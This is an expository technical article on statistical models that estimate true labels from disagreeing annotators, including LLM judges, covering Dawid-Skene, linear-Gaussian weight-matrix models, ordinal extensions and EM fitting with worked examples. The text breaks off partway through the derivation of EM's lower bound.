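# Estimating true labels from annotators who disagree: linear-Gaussian models of annotator bias and noise, and the evaluation of AI systems

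## What does it mean to recover a true label from annotators who disagree?

People who rate the same item seldom all agree. Annotator models are statistical methods for estimating the label an item should have from conflicting ratings. They treat this true label as a hidden quantity and each rating as a distorted copy of it, and they estimate the labels and the distortions together. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for medical records, and researchers have since applied it to medical images, text, recordings of emotion and the outputs of AI systems. An annotator can be a person or a program, and in AI evaluation it is now often a large language model. In the linear-Gaussian version of the model, an annotator's score is a weighted sum of the item's hidden qualities plus random error that follows a bell curve.

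### Three annotators and four answers

Suppose three annotators score the same four chatbot answers for helpfulness, from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented, and annotator 1 happens to give every answer its true score.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (accurate) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Annotator 2 (lenient) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Annotator 3 (erratic) | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
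| Mean | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Annotator 2 adds two points to every score. Annotator 3 is always off by three points, but is too high as often as too low, so this annotator's average is right. In practice nobody has the descriptions in brackets, and the usual remedy is to take the mean of the annotators' scores. Here the mean is the same for answers 3 and 4, although answer 4 is two points better, and it is 1.7 points too high for answer 2.

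The erratic annotator caused the tie. Leniency raises all four means by two thirds of a point and doesn't change the ranking. This holds only when every annotator rates every answer, which is rare because, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out, it would cost too much. If only annotator 2 had scored answer 2 and only annotator 1 had scored answer 3, the worse answer would have won by 7 to 6.

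For categorical labels, the counterpart of the mean is the majority vote. If the pass mark is 7, answers 2, 3 and 4 each pass by two votes to one, but only answer 4 should pass.

Averaging and voting both give every annotator the same weight. Ramakrishna, Gupta and Narayanan (2020), in *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations*, object that averaging assumes annotators are equally competent, which is not a safe assumption for anonymous online workers. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, raise the same objection to voting, because a single expert is outvoted when the novices all make the same mistake. Weighting the votes would help, but that requires a way to find the weights.

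### Four kinds of error

Annotator 2's error is a constant offset. Specialists in educational testing call it leniency, or severity when the scores are too low. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) looked for it in the scores of 15 trained people who had rated summaries of news articles on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. Most of the summaries were machine-written. At least three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient, and three others were mostly severe. When the researchers used a model to adjust for these tendencies, the ranking of the summarization systems changed.

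Correlation, a common check on annotators, cannot detect an offset, because it compares only how marks vary around each annotator's own average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 LLM judges (large language models that rate text) mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and the most generous judge were 219 points apart.

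An annotator can also have the right average and the wrong spread. Someone who avoids extremes might score the four answers 4, 5, 6 and 7. One of the 15 summary annotators did this. A straight line describes the habit well enough, with the score rising by only about 0.6 points for each point of true quality. Other misuse of a scale is less regular. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten survey questions about hateful comments. Their statistical model gives each annotator a severity and, separately, gives each response on the scale a threshold, which measures how hateful a comment must be before that response becomes more likely than the one below it. If a scale works, its thresholds rise in order. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, they were in no consistent order. The language models still agreed closely, scoring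 0.758 on the violence question by a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Close agreement is therefore poor evidence that the steps of a scale mean what their designer intended.

Leakage occurs when annotators score more than one quality and their view of one affects their score for another. For example, an annotator asked to score accuracy and fluency separately may give a fluent but false answer 7 for accuracy when it deserves 3. Psychologists call a common form of this the halo effect. Correlated scores do not prove leakage, because good writers may also get their facts right. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation that true abilities do not explain. Ramakrishna and colleagues found correlations between the rated qualities in almost every case across four collections of emotional recordings, for instance between how pleasant an emotion is and how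 intense it is. They attributed these correlations partly to the recordings and partly to the annotators' perceptions and biases, and only the annotators' part is leakage.

The remaining error is random noise, like annotator 3's errors, which follow no pattern that would help predict the next one. Even careful people produce noise, as when the same person rates the same item twice and gives it two different scores.

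### A little statistics

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared difference from their mean. It is 3.25 for each of annotators 1 and 2, and 12.25 for annotator 3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in points, like the scores. Covariance measures whether two annotators' scores tend to rise and fall together. For each item, we multiply one annotator's difference from their own mean by the other's, then average the products. Covariance is positive when both annotators tend to be above their averages on the same items.

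The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, and its mean and variance completely determine it. About two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Modellers often use it for annotators' errors because it is mathematically convenient and they seldom know the errors' true distribution.

A hidden variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that affects the data. Here it is the true label of item m, written z_m, while y_km is the rating that annotator k gives the item. The likelihood is the probability (or, on a continuous scale, the probability density) of the ratings actually given, calculated for each possible value of the unknowns. For example, annotator 3 scored answer 2 an 8. If the true label is 5, the error is three points. For an unbiased annotator with a standard deviation of three points, the density at 8 is still 61% of its peak,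 so the rating barely counts against a true label of 5. With a standard deviation of one point, the density is 1% of its peak, which nearly rules out a true label of 5. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means looking for the parameter values that make the whole table of ratings most probable.

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

The founding model of the field deals with categories. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often individual doctors err when the patient's true state is unknown. R Documentation's *Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery* describes their data. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before an operation on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist read every form three times, several weeks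 apart, which makes 315 ratings in all. This anaesthetist did not always give the same patient the same rating, and the third patient got a 1, another 1 and then a 2.

The model gives each doctor a table of error probabilities, with one row for each true class and one column for each rating. If the patient truly belongs to class 2, the doctor's rating is a random draw from row 2. A perfect doctor would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the likelihood. With π_c for the share of patients in class c, and θ_k(c, y) for the probability that doctor k answers y when the truth is c, the ratings of patient m have the probability

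Σ_c π_c × Π_k θ_k(c, y_km).

The likelihood of one patient's ratings is a sum over the possible true classes, in which each term is the class's share multiplied by the probability of each rating given that class. Multiplying these sums over the patients gives the likelihood of the whole data set. Dawid and Skene maximized it with EM (expectation-maximization), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden labels and re-estimating the parameters. They judged it "slow but sure".

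A worked case from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, shows how far the result can depart from a vote. There are two categories, and category 1 makes up 20% of the items. The three annotators have these habits:

| | Chance of answering 1 if the truth is 1 | Chance of answering 1 if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second annotator | 0.65 | 0.30 |
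| Third annotator | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The three annotators label an item 1, 1 and 2. For category 1 the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2 it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives category 1 a probability of 0.11, even though two of the three annotators chose it. The rarity of category 1 explains only part of this. If both categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 0.34, because the third annotator labels a true 1 as 2 only 10% of the time, while the other two label a true 2 as 1 40% and 30% of the time.

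The same arithmetic distinguishes biased annotators from uninformative ones. Someone who always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly is as informative as someone who is always right, if the model has learned which is which. Someone who answers "yes" nine times in ten whatever the truth contributes nothing, because their factor is the same for both labels and cancels. The tables don't account for differences in difficulty between items, so Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) add difficulty to the model in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. They also warn that the "gold standards" used in machine learning are often biased and almost always noisy.

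### Fine scales and several qualities

A table of error probabilities works well for four classes, but it grows quickly as classes are added. With C classes, it has C × (C − 1) free entries for each annotator, since every row must add up to one. That is 12 entries for the anaesthetists' scale, 90 for a ten-point scale and 9,900 for a hundred-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of ratings needed to fit the model grows at least as fast as the square of the number of categories. Rating several qualities also enlarges the table. Two ten-point scales modelled jointly have a hundred combinations, so they need 9,900 entries per annotator. Modelling the scales separately needs far fewer entries but misses any effect that one quality has on an annotator's rating of the other.

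The tables also ignore order. Scoring a 7 as an 8 is a much smaller error than scoring it as a 1, but the model treats the two errors as unrelated cells. When scores are numbers, a model needs far fewer parameters if it assumes that they rise linearly with the hidden label, with Gaussian noise around the line. Raykar and colleagues extended their method to continuous labels, such as the size of a lesion on a medical image. Zhu, Dunkley and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Continuous-valued Medical Labels using a Bayesian Model*, gave each annotator a constant bias as well as a noise variance. They worked on the timing of heartbeats, where some annotators consistently measure an interval as too long or too short. Ramakrishna and colleagues extended the linear model to several qualities by giving each annotator a noise variance and a matrix of weights for how much every hidden quality contributes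 to every score. For two qualities, that is five parameters per annotator.

### Judging annotators without the truth

All of these models face a circular problem. Estimating the true labels requires knowing which annotators are reliable, which in turn requires knowing the true labels. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that appointing a trusted expert doesn't solve this, because somebody must first establish that the expert can be trusted.

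The pattern of agreement offers a partial way out, and the opening table is enough to show it. Assume that each score is the hidden label plus the annotator's constant offset plus noise, and that the annotators' noise is independent. Two annotators then move together only because both follow the hidden label, so their covariance estimates the variance of the hidden labels themselves. In the table every pair has a covariance of 3.25. Any variance that an annotator shows beyond 3.25 must be noise. For annotators 1 and 2 there is none. For annotator 3 there is 12.25 − 3.25 = 9, the square of the three-point errors, and the calculation used no true label. (Four items give such an exact answer only because the example was made to fit. With real ratings it takes many more.)

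This calculation cannot show which annotators are lenient. The table would be the same if annotator 2 were right and the other two were both severe by two points. It is also unsafe to assume that annotators' errors are independent. When two annotators share an error, such as a preference for long answers, it raises their covariance just as real quality does, so the model treats it as part of the hidden label. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case, in which two annotators always answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly and therefore agree perfectly. Raykar and colleagues concede that independence generally fails in their own field, since nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer.

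Recovering a true label also assumes that each item has exactly one, which the ratings alone cannot establish. Pullin and colleagues claim to estimate the true class only to the extent that such a class is meaningful and well defined, and Ibrahim and colleagues name medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic merit as areas where it may not be. The model estimates the common quantity that best accounts for the ratings. The assumption that this quantity is the truth is easier to defend for the length of a heartbeat interval than for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer.

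## How does the linear-Gaussian model describe an annotator?

The simplest linear-Gaussian model describes an annotator by a single number, the size of that person's random errors. In the version that Raykar and colleagues use for continuous labels, each annotator reports the true value plus noise:

y_km = z_m + η_km, with η_km ~ N(0, τ_k²).

Here N(0, τ_k²) is the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ_k². This annotator has no constant offset, uses the scale as intended and is equally noisy on every item. The annotator's precision is the reciprocal of the noise variance, 1/τ_k², so a noise variance of 4 means a precision of 0.25.

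### Why precise annotators get more weight

Suppose we know the noise variances and estimate one item's label by a weighted average, Σ_k a_k y_km. If the weights a_k add up to one, the estimate is right on average. Because the annotators' errors are independent, its variance is Σ_k a_k² τ_k², and we want the weights that minimize this variance.

Move a small amount of weight, δ, from annotator j to annotator k. The variance changes by about 2δ(a_k τ_k² − a_j τ_j²). Unless the bracket is zero, moving weight in one direction or the other lowers the variance. At the minimum, a_k τ_k² must therefore be the same for every annotator, which makes each weight proportional to the annotator's precision:

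ẑ_m = Σ_k (y_km / τ_k²) / Σ_k (1 / τ_k²).

This is the precision-weighted mean. Its variance is 1 / Σ_k (1/τ_k²), so the precisions of the annotators simply add up.

Suppose two careful annotators each have a noise variance of 1 and an erratic one has a noise variance of 9. The right weights are 47%, 47% and 5%, and the weighted estimate has a variance of 0.47. The plain mean of the three has a variance of 1.22, which is worse than using either careful annotator alone. Dropping the erratic annotator and averaging the other two gives a variance of 0.50, slightly worse than the weighted estimate from all three.

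Video engineers have long preferred to exclude unreliable viewers. A standard procedure for picture-quality tests counts how often a viewer's score is far from the average, and discards all scores from viewers whose scores are far off too often. In *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020) proposed precision weights instead. They described these as "soft" rejection, because a viewer who scores at random gets a large noise variance and hardly any weight. According to *zrec robust recovery of mean and percentile opinion scores*, two recommendations of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets such standards, now include a procedure of this kind.

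The argument about weights depends only on the variances and the independence of the errors, so it holds even if the noise is not Gaussian. If the noise is Gaussian, the precision-weighted mean is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the log-likelihood is then −Σ_k (y_km − z_m)² / 2τ_k² plus a constant.

Raykar and colleagues also predict the label from measured features of the item. The error in this prediction has variance σ², the label variance. They merge σ² and τ_k² into one variance per annotator because a single rating depends only on the sum of the two variances. But annotators who rate the same item share its prediction error, so the covariance between their ratings gives σ² separately, as the covariance of 3.25 did in the opening table. Merging the variances also distorts the weights. With σ² = 4, the merged variances of the three annotators are 5, 5 and 13, and the erratic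 annotator's weight rises from 5% to 16%.

### Several qualities and a matrix of weights

Ramakrishna and colleagues keep the two variances apart and let each item have several hidden qualities. Their model has two equations:

z_m = Θᵀx_m + ε_m, with ε_m ~ N(0, σ²I)

y_km = F_k z_m + η_km, with η_km ~ N(0, τ_k²I).

The first equation predicts the hidden label from the item's features, x_m, using a table of coefficients, Θ. When the items were news headlines, for example, the features were a few hundred numbers that a pretrained language model produced to summarize each headline. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ²I means that every quality has the same label variance and that the prediction errors for different qualities are independent. The second equation models the annotator's scores as the hidden label multiplied by the weight matrix F_k, plus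 noise.

Take an invented annotator who scores chatbot answers for fluency and accuracy and has this weight matrix:

| | Effect of true fluency | Effect of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On the fluency score | 0.6 | 0 |
| On the accuracy score | 0.5 | 1 |

Each entry is the number of points a score rises when one true quality rises by one point and the other stays the same. The 0.6 means that the annotator avoids the extremes of the fluency scale. A 1 in its place would mean that the annotator uses the scale as intended, a 0 that the score doesn't depend on true fluency, and a negative number that the annotator reverses the scale. The 0 in the top row means that accuracy doesn't affect the fluency score.

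The 0.5 is leakage from fluency into the accuracy score. If one answer is two points more fluent than another, this annotator also gives it an unearned extra point for accuracy. A negative entry here would describe an annotator who distrusts polished prose and gives it a lower accuracy score. Leakage can run in only one direction, as in this matrix.

The number of weights in the matrix is the square of the number of qualities. Annotators rated the headlines on seven qualities (six emotions and an overall positive or negative tone), so the model needs 49 weights and a noise variance for each annotator. Even without noise, an annotator would have to rate at least seven headlines before the weights could be worked out.

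Two things outside the annotator's matrix can look like leakage, and the model represents neither separately. One is a real correlation between the qualities. The model assumes that the features predict all such correlation, so a fitted model tends to include any remaining correlation in every annotator's weight matrix. Leakage that appears in every matrix may therefore reflect a property of the items.

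The other is correlated noise. Suppose the annotator's impression of fluency, mistakes included, leaks into the accuracy score. An annotator who overrates an answer's fluency by a point then also overrates its accuracy by half a point, so the errors in the two scores are correlated. Noise with covariance τ_k²I cannot represent this correlation. *An Expectation Maximization Approach to Joint Modeling of Multidimensional Ratings* (Ramakrishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced a model that can. It has no weight matrix, but it gives each annotator a constant offset and a full covariance matrix for the noise.

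However, covariances are hard to estimate from a few ratings. Ramakrishna (2019), in *Computational Models for Multidimensional Annotations of Affect*, fitted the earlier model to 244 recordings of children's speech. 124 online annotators had rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and some had rated only two recordings. When the model used the covariances to predict a person's pronunciation score from that person's other three scores, the mean squared error rose from 0.69 to 26, which Ramakrishna attributes to poor estimates of the covariances.

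### Adding a constant offset

The 2020 model dropped the offset, so it cannot represent leniency directly. Annotator 2 in the opening table added two points to true labels of 3, 5, 6 and 8. If scores must be a multiple of the label, the best-fitting weight is 1.33, which predicts scores of 4.0, 6.6, 8.0 and 10.6 and leaves errors that the model treats as noise with a variance of 0.39. The model would therefore describe a perfectly consistent annotator who adds two points as a slightly noisy one who exaggerates differences.

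A vector b_k, with one entry per quality, repairs this:

y_km = F_k z_m + b_k + η_km.

For annotator 2, the weight is then 1, the offset is 2 and the noise is zero. Because the offset b_k has several entries, the model can describe an annotator who is lenient about fluency and severe about accuracy. All the original model's formulas still hold if we first subtract b_k from the annotator's ratings.

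Subtracting each annotator's average score before fitting the model corrects for leniency or severity only if the annotators rated comparable items. Otherwise, an annotator who happened to receive the worst answers would look severe. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating offsets and labels together. They assume that the offsets average zero, because the ratings show only relative leniency.

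### Combining the ratings of one item

Once we know the parameters, the model yields a posterior for each item, that is, a probability distribution for its hidden label given the ratings. Up to a constant, the logarithm of its density at a possible label z is

−|z − Θᵀx_m|² / 2σ² − Σ_k |y_km − F_k z|² / 2τ_k².

The first term penalizes labels far from what the features predict, and each term of the sum penalizes labels that would make an annotator's ratings surprising. The whole expression is quadratic in z, so the posterior is Gaussian. Collecting the squared terms gives its precision matrix, and setting the derivative to zero gives its mean:

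P = I/σ² + Σ_k F_kᵀF_k / τ_k²

posterior mean = P⁻¹ (Θᵀx_m/σ² + Σ_k F_kᵀy_km / τ_k²).

The sums run over the annotators who rated the item. This is the precision-weighted mean again, with matrices in place of numbers. The prediction from the features counts as one more annotator, with no leakage and a noise variance of σ². Multiplying by F_kᵀ makes each score count as evidence about every quality that influences it, so an accuracy score that is also influenced by fluency counts as evidence about fluency. Ramakrishna and colleagues write the same posterior in terms of covariances. Their version inverts a matrix with one row per score. For ten annotators and seven qualities, that matrix has 70 rows, while the one in the formula above has seven.

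Suppose two annotators rate a chatbot answer, and scores are measured in points above or below an average answer. The features predict an average answer, (0, 0), with σ² = 1. Annotator A has no leakage and a noise variance of 1. Annotator B has a noise variance of 0.5, but half of an answer's fluency leaks into B's accuracy score, so B's weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1).

| | Fluency | Accuracy |
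|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 2 | 0 |
| Annotator B | 2 | 1 |
| Plain mean | 2 | 0.5 |
| Posterior mean | 1.53 | 0.12 |

The features add I to the precision matrix, and so does annotator A. Annotator B adds a matrix with the rows (2.5, 1) and (1, 2), which makes the total P = [[4.5, 1], [1, 4]]. In the bracket of the formula for the mean, the features contribute (0, 0), annotator A (2, 0) and annotator B (5, 2), which add up to (7, 2). The posterior mean therefore solves two equations:

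4.5 × fluency + accuracy = 7

fluency + 4 × accuracy = 2.

The solution is 26/17 for fluency and 2/17 for accuracy.

Both annotators gave fluency a 2, but the estimate is 1.53 because it also depends on the prediction from the features. Answers that good are rare if hidden labels scatter around zero with a variance of 1, so part of the high score is probably luck. Statisticians call this shift towards the prediction shrinkage. It would be weaker with more annotators, or more precise ones.

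The accuracy estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.12 because of the leakage. If the true label were (2, 0), annotator B's expected accuracy score would be 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1, which is the score B gave, so the two annotators only appear to disagree about accuracy. The posterior mean would be (2, 0) if the features carried no information about the true label. Shrinkage lowers the fluency estimate to 1.53, so leakage explains only 0.76 of B's accuracy score. The model attributes part of the remaining 0.24 to true accuracy, which puts the accuracy estimate slightly above zero. A model that ignored the leakage would have given (1.5, 0.5).

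The inverse of P is the posterior covariance. Here both qualities have a standard deviation of about half a point, and their covariance is slightly negative, at −0.06. It is negative because if the answer is more fluent than estimated, more of B's accuracy score was leakage, and the answer is less accurate than estimated. These estimates depend on having the right matrix for annotator B, which in practice EM has to estimate from the same ratings.

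### Relatives of the model

Ramakrishna and colleagues present their model as an extension of factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain the correlations among many test scores by a few hidden factors. If we stack all the annotators' scores for an item in one column, and stack their weight matrices to match, the hidden qualities are the factors and the weights are the factor loadings. The covariance between the scores of two annotators j and k is σ²F_jF_kᵀ, with no contribution from the noise. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, the model predicts the factors from features and gives all of an annotator's scores the same noise variance.

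With a single quality, the model is an old acquaintance from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes, where tests take the place of annotators. Parallel tests measure the same trait with the same weight and the same error variance, and a plain average is the best way to combine them. In 1971 the statistician Karl Jöreskog studied what he called congeneric tests, which measure the same trait but may each have their own weight, offset and error variance:

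y_km = b_k + f_k z_m + η_km.

The information in such a rating depends on f_k²/τ_k². An annotator who uses only half the scale, with f_k = 0.5, therefore needs a quarter of the noise variance to be as useful as one who uses the full scale. A small noise variance alone does not make a good annotator. Someone who gives every item a 7 has no noise variance, but their ratings do not distinguish between items.

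Canonical correlation analysis, another related method, takes two sets of measurements of the same items and finds the weighted sum of each set that makes the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) explains that Francis Bach and Michael Jordan showed in 2005 that this amounts to fitting a model with a hidden vector shared by both sets. Each set is a linear function of the shared vector plus noise, and the noise may be correlated within a set. If each set holds one annotator's scores, this is an annotator model. If the noise is uncorrelated within each set, the model becomes factor analysis. *Bayesian Group Factor Analysis* (2011) notes that ordinary factor analysis also results when every set contains a single variable.

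*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that the method recovers the shared vector only up to an invertible linear transformation, so we may not be able to tell from the ratings alone which direction is fluency and which is accuracy.

Nicolaou, Pavlovic and Pantic (2014), in *Dynamic Probabilistic CCA for Analysis of Affective Behavior*, extended the approach to any number of annotators who rate emotions in video. They add a private hidden vector u_km for each annotator:

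y_km = F_k z_m + B_k u_km + η_km.

The private vector represents what one annotator reacts to and the others do not, and the matrix B_k spreads this reaction over the annotator's scores. Averaging over all possible values of the private vector gives noise with covariance B_kB_kᵀ + τ_k²I. The model of Ramakrishna and colleagues lacks this correlated noise. Nicolaou and colleagues point out that the model of Raykar and colleagues is the special case in which F_k is the identity and B_k is zero.

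| Model | Weight on the hidden label | Constant offset | Noise of one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tests | 1 | None | Same variance for everyone |
| Raykar and colleagues | 1 | None | Own variance |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | Own number | Own variance |
| Jöreskog's congeneric tests | Own number | Own number | Own variance |
| Ramakrishna, earlier model | Identity matrix | Own vector | Own full covariance |
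| Nicolaou and colleagues | Own matrix | None | Own variance plus private vector |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Own matrix | None | Own variance |

### Straight lines and bell curves

The linear model assumes that a one-point change in true quality has the same effect everywhere on the scale. Ramakrishna and colleagues had ten graduate students rate the brightness and saturation of a coloured video. More saturated colours look brighter than they are, which is an example of leakage. Yet when both properties varied at once, the model with weight matrices did only about as well as one that treated each property separately. They suspect that the true dependence was not linear, and propose replacing z_m in the second equation with a vector that includes non-linear functions of it, such as squares or products of qualities. The posterior would then no longer be Gaussian in general, and the simple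 formula for its mean would no longer apply.

A scale from 1 to 5 also breaks the assumption of Gaussian noise. Suppose an item's true score is 5 and the annotator's noise has a standard deviation of one point. Under the Gaussian model, half of the ratings would be above 5. On the real scale these ratings become 5s, so only the downward errors remain and the average rating is about 4.6. The best items therefore look worse than they are, even when no annotator is severe.

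The steps of the scale may also be unequal. Raykar and Yu, in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, consider it a mistake to average such ratings, because the difference between 3 and 5 need not equal the difference between 1 and 3. Their objection also applies to the precision-weighted mean.

Ordinal models deal with both problems by separating the annotator's impression from the rating. The impression is the hidden true label plus Gaussian noise, and the rating depends on which thresholds the impression falls between. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) puts the thresholds halfway between whole numbers. If the true label is 4.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, the annotator answers 5 when the impression exceeds 4.5, which happens 35% of the time. The answer is 4 in 46% of cases and 3 or less in 19%.

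Raykar and Yu give each annotator personal thresholds, so two people can see the same thing and still choose different numbers. The hidden label in their model is binary, such as malignant or benign. Lakshminarayanan and Teh warn that when the hidden label is continuous, personal thresholds leave its scale undetermined. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem, but they again assume equal steps between the numbers.

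A single noise variance also describes occasional carelessness badly. An annotator might have an error variance of 0.25 on most items but click at random on one in ten, with an error variance of 4. The overall variance is then 0.625, so the model cuts this annotator's weight by 60% on every item, including the nine in ten that deserve full weight. Lakshminarayanan and Teh instead treat each rating as either a considered judgment or a random click, and estimate how often each annotator clicks at random. They tested this by adding as many as nine random ratings per item to real data. The mean, the median and the majority vote became much worse, while the versions of their model that allowed for random clicks held up well. Among those versions, the ones with thresholds did better than those that treated ratings as continuous.

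### Hard items and uneven expertise

In the posterior formula, P depends on who rated the item but not on the ratings they gave. The uncertainty is the same whether two annotators both give an answer 5 out of 10 or one gives it 1 and the other 9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, every item therefore gets a confidence interval of the same width when every annotator rates every item. But some items are harder to judge than others, as Raykar and colleagues acknowledge for growths on medical images.

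The usual extension makes the noise depend on the item. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, estimated the ambiguity of each video's content along with each viewer's bias and consistency. Li and colleagues left ambiguity out of their 2020 model to make the fitting faster and more stable. Lakshminarayanan and Teh multiplied each annotator's precision by a number that represents how easy the item is.

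A hard item reduces the precision of all its annotators by the same factor, so their relative weights do not change. However, the estimate for a hard item moves closer to what the model would have predicted without ratings, and an error on that item counts less against the annotator who made it. The errors still have to be independent, so a hard item that misleads everyone in the same direction remains a problem.

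Lakshminarayanan and Teh compared these models on two collections of ratings of how relevant a web page is to a search query. The Yandex collection has about 40,000 ratings on a five-point scale, and the TREC collection about 92,000 on a three-point scale. Expert labels served as the truth, and the numbers are mean squared errors:

| | Yandex | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| Continuous model of Raykar and colleagues | 0.691 | 0.685 |
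| Ordinal model without difficulty | 0.653 | 0.675 |
| Ordinal model with difficulty for each item | 0.654 | 0.606 |

The ordinal model improved on the continuous one in both collections, though only slightly on TREC, and part of the gain may come from its allowance for random clicks. Modelling difficulty made no difference on Yandex, but without it both models did worse than the plain mean on TREC. The much older method of Dawid and Skene, which ignores the order of the categories, correlated slightly better with the expert labels on TREC, at 0.423 against 0.413. With three categories, its table of error probabilities is small enough to estimate, and the method doesn't require the labels to follow a line or a series of steps.

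Difficulty affects all annotators alike, but expertise may vary from one kind of item to another. One person may be reliable on medical answers and poor on legal ones, while another is the reverse. No constant noise variance can describe either of them. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, give the example of blurred medical images, which trouble some radiologists more than others. They let the noise variance of each annotator depend on the features of the item:

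τ_k²(x_m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_kᵀx_m − γ_k)).

The vector w_k describes which features make annotator k less reliable, and γ_k sets the general level. The formula keeps the variance between 0 and 1, which suits the yes-or-no labels they mainly studied. Ratings on a wider scale would need another positive function, such as an exponential. Unlike difficulty, this extension changes the annotators' relative weights from item to item, so the medical expert can get more weight on medical answers.

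Each feature adds one parameter per annotator. Ramakrishna's recordings of children's speech had 474 acoustic features, and the average annotator had rated about 30 recordings, far too few to estimate 475 parameters. A modeller would have to choose a few features in advance, such as the topic of the question or the length of the answer.

An annotator's tiredness also can't be predicted from features of the item. Nicolaou and colleagues model emotion ratings that people give continuously while a video plays, and let each hidden vector, shared or private, depend on its own value a moment earlier. The model can then estimate each annotator's uncertainty at every point in the recording, whereas the simpler models give one figure for the whole recording.

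## How does EM estimate the labels and the annotators together?

The posterior formula gives an item's label once we know the weight matrices and the variances, but in practice we don't know them. If we knew the true labels, we could estimate the weights and the size of the errors by regressing each annotator's scores on the labels. EM starts from a rough guess at the labels and alternates between these two calculations until the estimates stop changing.

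### What makes the likelihood hard to maximize

Write N(y; μ, C) for the density at y of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C. The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood of all the ratings:

log L = Σ_m log ∫ N(z; Θᵀx_m, σ²I) × Π_k N(y_km; F_k z, τ_k²I) dz.

For each possible label z, the first factor is the density of that label given the item's features, and the product is the density of the ratings given that label. The integral adds up the results over all possible labels, as Dawid and Skene's formula sums over the possible classes.

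Ramakrishna and colleagues call it intractable to optimize this expression directly, because the integral stands inside the logarithm. The integral itself is not the obstacle. If we stack an item's ratings in one column y_m, and the weight matrices in one tall matrix F to match, then y_m is Gaussian with mean FΘᵀx_m and covariance

S = σ²FFᵀ + T,

where T has the annotators' noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The log-likelihood is therefore, up to a constant,

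−½ Σ_m [ log|S| + (y_m − FΘᵀx_m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y_m − FΘᵀx_m) ].

A computer can evaluate this quickly for any given parameters. What is missing is a formula for the parameters that maximize it. In the simplest case, with one quality and every weight equal to 1, the determinant gives

log|S| = Σ_k log τ_k² + log(1 + σ² Σ_k 1/τ_k²).

The first term has a separate part for each annotator, but the second term and S⁻¹ each combine all their variances. Setting the derivatives to zero therefore gives equations in which every unknown depends on all the others. Fukasaku, Hirose and colleagues (2024), in *Algebraic approach to maximum likelihood factor analysis*, write out the corresponding equations for factor analysis and note that they have no closed-form solution. "Intractable" here means only that we have to search for the maximum step by step.

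Instead of using EM, one can maximize the log-likelihood by following its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Newton's method also uses the log-likelihood's curvature to choose the length of each step, and quasi-Newton methods approximate the curvature to save computation. The standard factor-analysis function in the statistics program R uses a quasi-Newton method.

Neither approach is always better. *Full information maximum likelihood estimation in factor analysis* compared them in 2013 on a web questionnaire about first impressions with many missing answers. A quasi-Newton method took 25.8 minutes and ordinary EM took nine hours, but the quasi-Newton method diverged from two of ten starting points, while EM reached the solution from all ten. The paper's version of EM, adapted to missing data, took 7.81 seconds. Fukasaku and colleagues ran three algorithms from the same 100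 starting points on artificial data. The results of all three depended on the starting point, and the quasi-Newton method sometimes returned noise variances of zero or below. EM cannot return a negative variance, because it calculates each variance as an average of squares.

### A lower bound that is easier to maximize

EM replaces the awkward log-likelihood with a simpler function that never exceeds it. This relies on Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, which has a base-10 logarithm of 1.70, while the average of their logarithms, 0 and 2, is 1.

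Write p(y_m, z) for the whole expression under the integral, and choose any probability distribution q_m(z) over the possible labels of item m. Multiplying and dividing by q_m turns the integral into an average, to which the inequality applies:

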